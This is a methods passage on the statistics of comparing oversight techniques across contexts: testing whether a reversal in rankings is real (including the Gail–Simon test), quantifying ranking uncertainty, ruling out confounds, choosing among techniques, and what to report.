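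Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating the study before recruiting anyone, using an ideal evaluator who makes the best possible use of the information. If 90% of the publisher's summaries are right, a reviewer who passes everything scores 90%, and a perfect reviewer scores 100%. Two techniques that both improve on passing everything can't differ by more than 10 points, so a study planned around a 10-point gap would almost certainly fail. The publisher could instead include more wrong summaries, record accuracy separately for right and wrong ones, and use those figures to calculate the ranking at the real error rate.

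## Testing whether a reversal is real and reporting it

Two contexts can produce different rankings by chance alone. Suppose technique A is truly 3 points better than technique B in both contexts, with accuracies near 70% and 200 independent judgments in each arm. The measured lead has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so B will score higher in a given context about 26% of the time. The two contexts will therefore have different winners about 38% of the time. Even with 500 judgments per arm, the winners will differ about a quarter of the time. Longer rankings are even less stable. Five equally good techniques can finish in 120 different orders, so two contexts would produce the same order only 1 time in 120 on average.

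### Significant in one context but not in the other

Researchers often test A's lead separately in each context, find that it is significant in only one, and conclude that the context made a difference. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a post on a statistics blog, shows why this is a mistake with an example of two experiments. The estimated effect is 25 in one and 10 in the other, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so it could easily be chance.

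Researchers often conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, without testing the difference itself. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles and found 157 in which this mistake was possible. Of these, 79 made it and 78 tested the difference correctly. The COVID-19 debate experiment could lead readers to the same mistake. Debate's lead was significant only among mainstream judges, but the direct test for an effect of beliefs was not significant.

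The correct test is for an interaction, which is the difference between A's lead in one context and its lead in the other. An interaction can be a change in the size of A's lead, which medical statisticians call quantitative, or a reversal, which they call qualitative. The standard test detects both kinds without distinguishing them, so a significant interaction does not establish a reversal.

*Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) gives an example from a trial of cooling patients during surgery for a burst brain aneurysm. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients recovered well, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The interaction was significant (p = 0.03), so cooling probably helped men more than women. But the 2-point deficit among women could easily have been due to chance, and two tests for a reversal both gave p >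 0.2.

### The Gail–Simon test

One of those two tests comes from Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*. It has four steps:

1. In each context, divide A's lead over B by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares from the contexts where A led. Do the same for the contexts where B led.
3. Take the smaller of the two totals, Q.
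4. Compare Q with a critical value. At the 5% level, this is 2.71 for two contexts, 4.23 for three and 5.43 for four.

Q is zero if the same technique led in every context. With two contexts, the test requires each technique to lead in one of them by at least 1.645 standard errors, the square root of 2.71. A false alarm is most likely when A has a huge true lead in one context and is exactly tied with B in the other. The threshold limits false alarms to 5% in that case, because B will appear to lead by at least 1.645 standard errors in the second context 5% of the time. According to SAS's software manual *The FREQ Procedure*, the p-value for two contexts is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q.

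The fraud studies provide a worked example, with each study as a context. In each, the lead is the accuracy with the model's score minus the accuracy with data alone. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of decisions per arm, the standard error is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n).

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per arm | 200 | 500 |
| Lead of the model score (points) | −11.0 | +5.6 |
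| Standard error (points) | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Lead ÷ standard error | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| Squared | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Q is 4.8, well above 2.71, and p is about 0.014. If the decisions were independent, the reversal would be unlikely to be chance.

However, all the decisions came from the same three analysts. If clustering halved the information in each study, the squared standard errors would double, Q would fall to about 2.4, and the test would no longer be significant (p about 0.06). The interaction would still be significant, because the two leads differ by 16.6 points, about 2.1 times the larger standard error. These results would support the conclusion that the score's effect differed between the studies, but not that it changed from harmful to helpful.

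Nobody knows how much the clustering reduced the information in the data. Each analyst made about 167 decisions per arm in the second study, so by the usual formula a correlation of only 0.006 between decisions by the same analyst would halve the information. But every analyst worked in every arm, which largely cancels differences in their general skill. It would not cancel differences in how much the score helped each analyst, and three analysts are too few to measure those. The test also assumes independent groups, but the second study reused the first study's orders, though no analyst saw the same order twice.

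Searching every pair for reversals also turns up changes in order that have little statistical support. The two studies share five arms, which make ten pairs, and seven of the ten change order between the studies. Only the pair in the table has a Q above 2.71. The next highest Q is 1.5, for data alone against TreeInterpreter. LIME and TreeSHAP also swap places, with a Q of about 0.08, but neither study established any order among the explainers on accuracy. Jesus and colleagues could separate the explainers only on speed, where TreeInterpreter was fastest, and Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference between them on any measure.

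Someone who checked all ten pairs and reported the strongest reversal should multiply its p-value by ten, which gives 0.14. This correction is less clearly needed for the comparison of the score with data alone, because it was the first hypothesis in both papers.

A test that finds no reversal does not show that the ranking is stable. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the standard tests for reversals as biased and not very powerful. If each technique truly leads in one of two contexts by a tiny margin, the Gail–Simon test will detect the reversal only about 0.5% of the time. The statisticians whose work Bayman and colleagues review recommend testing for any interaction first and using the overall result if that test finds none.

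Bayman and colleagues instead calculate the probability of a reversal. In the aneurysm trial, they began with a 16% probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other, and the data raised it to 64%. But the probability that it helped one sex and harmed the other by 10 points or more, the smallest difference they considered medically important, was effectively zero. Researchers comparing oversight techniques could likewise decide in advance how large a lead would change their choice, because a reversal from 1 point ahead to 1 point behind may be real but too small to matter.

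### Uncertainty in a whole ranking

When researchers compare more than two techniques, they can report the range of ranks each one could plausibly have. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds this range by testing every pair for a significant difference. A technique's best rank is one plus the number of techniques significantly better than it. Its worst rank is the total number of techniques minus the number significantly worse than it.

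In the second fraud study, LIME, random explanations, the model score and TreeSHAP are each significantly more accurate than data alone in simple tests that treat the decisions as independent. No other pair of arms differs significantly. Data alone could therefore rank anywhere from fifth to seventh, and each of those four arms from first to sixth.

But seven arms make 21 pairs. If all the arms were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one pair would appear to differ at the 5% level about 66% of the time. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on until a result is no longer significant. The smallest p-value here, for LIME against data alone, is about 0.009, which becomes 0.19 when multiplied by 21. After correction, no pair differs significantly, and every arm could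 rank anywhere from first to seventh.

The size of the correction for multiple comparisons depends on the question. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, distinguish a range for one item's rank, ranges that hold for all the items at once, and a list of the items that could be among the best. A team that wants to know only the rank of "data alone" has to correct for its 6 comparisons with the other items, instead of the 21 comparisons between all pairs. A team choosing a technique mostly needs the list of items that could be among the best.

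The bootstrap is another way to measure uncertainty. Researchers draw a random sample from their data, with replacement, rank the techniques using that sample, and repeat the process thousands of times. If a technique comes first in only 60% of the samples, its first-place ranking is uncertain.

*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) shows that bootstrapping a ranking can mislead when items are nearly tied. Suppose two techniques are equally good, but A happens to lead by one standard error. The bootstrap samples will center on that chance lead, and A will come first in about 84% of them, although it would win only half of all new studies. Smaller samples reduce this overconfidence: at a quarter of the size, A would come first in about 69%. But they also make real differences harder to detect, and there is no universal rule for choosing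 their size.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) applied the smaller-sample method to a leaderboard of 173 AI models on 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%, but each had only about a 30% probability of ranking first. Thirteen models formed a leading group with no clear order.

The same study also found that the leaders' scores were probably about 0.9 points too high. When researchers pick the top score from many, they tend to pick one that benefited from luck. The same happens when they pick the best oversight technique in each context, so the winners' leads will usually shrink in a new study. One remedy is to choose the winner using half the cases and measure its lead on the other half.

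Neighboring ranks are the hardest to separate. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compares 32 combinations of AI models on continuing a story. Of the 496 pairs, 476 differed significantly, but only 17 of the 31 neighboring pairs did. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) could separate only 3 of 15 neighboring pairs of models on programming problems. A reversal between first and last place therefore deserves more attention than a swap between third and fourth.

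All these methods also depend on what researchers count as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 language models on exam questions from 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinct. When they used one average per subject, the ranges overlapped, and three different models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses, but only the second shows how the ranking might change with new subjects.

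If a claim about oversight techniques is meant to hold for new evaluators, the analysis has to treat each evaluator as one observation, and if it is meant to hold for new cases, each case has to be one observation. Each fraud study had only three evaluators, so an average lead has to be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

A narrow range of ranks can still come from an unfair comparison. In *One prompt is not enough* (2026), either of two models could have a bootstrap rank interval containing only first place if the researchers gave that model its best prompt and its rivals their worst.

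### Other changes that look like reversals

Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, something other than the intended change in context may have altered the order.

| What else changed | How it can alter the order | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | One ranking uses accuracy and the other uses time, money or confidence | Calculate the same measures in both contexts |
| The mix of cases | The techniques help with different kinds of case | Compare accuracy on each kind, then recalculate both rankings for the same mix |
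| The room for improvement | Nearly everyone scores close to the maximum or minimum, so noise decides the order | Look at the unaided scores and how widely scores vary |
| The participants | People in one context are more skilled, practiced or skeptical | Check for random assignment, or compare only people who took part in both |

A reversal caused by a different mix of cases is real, but attributing it to a hint or new instruction that changed at the same time would be a mistake.

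Changes in the size of an effect are more sensitive to the measure than reversals are. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a mentoring program that reduces the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The effect is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote workers as a proportion (76% against 30%). In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call such interactions removable because a change of scale can make them disappear.

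A reversal remains under any rescaling that keeps better scores ranked above worse ones. If A is more accurate than B in one context and less accurate in the other, their ranking will also reverse under error rates or log odds, but it may not under a money measure like Percent Dollar Regret.

Ceiling and floor effects can also hide a real difference. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* found that they pull estimates of a true difference toward zero and narrow the confidence interval. An easy test can therefore seem to give precise evidence that two techniques are equally good.

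### One ranking per context, an average or the worst case

If the order does change, researchers still have to tell readers which technique to use. The table continues the example of the publisher that wants reviewers to catch wrong summaries. Most of the wrong summaries in its news division contain false claims, while most in its research division leave out something important. The news division produces 60% of the summaries. All the accuracies in the table are invented.

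| Technique | News (%) | Research (%) | Average weighted by use (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | **85** | 55 | 73.0 | 55 |
| Critique | 56 | **84** | 67.2 | 56 |
| Quotations and critique | 82 | 66 | **75.6** | 66 |
| Checklist | 71 | 70 | 70.6 | **70** |

Quotations rank first in one division and critiques in the other. The combination has the best average but ranks first in neither division, and the checklist has the best worst-case result.

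Separate rankings are most useful when the publisher can tell which context applies and can use a different technique in each. Giving quotations to the news reviewers and critiques to the research reviewers would produce an average accuracy of 84.6%, nine points better than any single technique. This isn't possible when the context is something reviewers can't observe, such as whether the AI is right about the case they are reviewing.

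If the publisher has to pick one technique, choosing the one with the highest weighted average gives the most correct decisions, provided the weights are right. Here that is the combination, when the news division produces between about 41% and 79% of the summaries. Reporting that range is more useful than reporting the average alone, because readers with a different mix of summaries can see whether the same choice suits them.

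Ranking techniques by their worst-case score makes sense when nobody knows how to weight the contexts, or when poor performance in one context would be very harmful. But this ranking ignores how rare the worst context is, and it can change if researchers add or drop a context. Noise also tends to make the lowest of several measured scores too low, so a technique may look bad only because it received few judgments in one context. Researchers should therefore report the uncertainty of the worst-case score.

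### What to report

Readers can judge whether a ranking will hold in their own setting if the published report includes the following:

- **The intended use and the full context.** This includes the exact instructions, screenshots, time limits, payments, hints, access to source material, and what evaluators heard about the AI's reliability.
- **Results for every technique in every context,** including the controls.
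- **Separate accuracy for each important kind of case,** such as those where the AI was right and those where it was wrong, so that readers can recalculate the ranking for their own mix.
- **The numbers of evaluators, cases and judgments in each cell,** with an explanation of how the analysis handled repeated judgments by the same person or of the same case.
- **The lead in each context, the difference between the leads, and a confidence interval for each.** Any claim of a reversal also needs a test for a change of sign. If the standard errors are available, readers can run the Gail–Simon test themselves with Held's *gailSimon*, a function for the statistics program R.
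- **The range of plausible ranks, or a list of techniques that could be the best,** with the number of comparisons the researchers made and which of them they had planned.
- **Who took part and how the researchers assigned them,** including exclusions, returning participants, the order of the arms and any changes made partway through.
- **The weights behind any average,** and how far they could change before another technique came first.
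- **The individual judgments, with anonymous codes for evaluators and cases.** Readers can use these to apply their own measure of success, change the mix of cases, or check whether a few people or cases produced the reversal.
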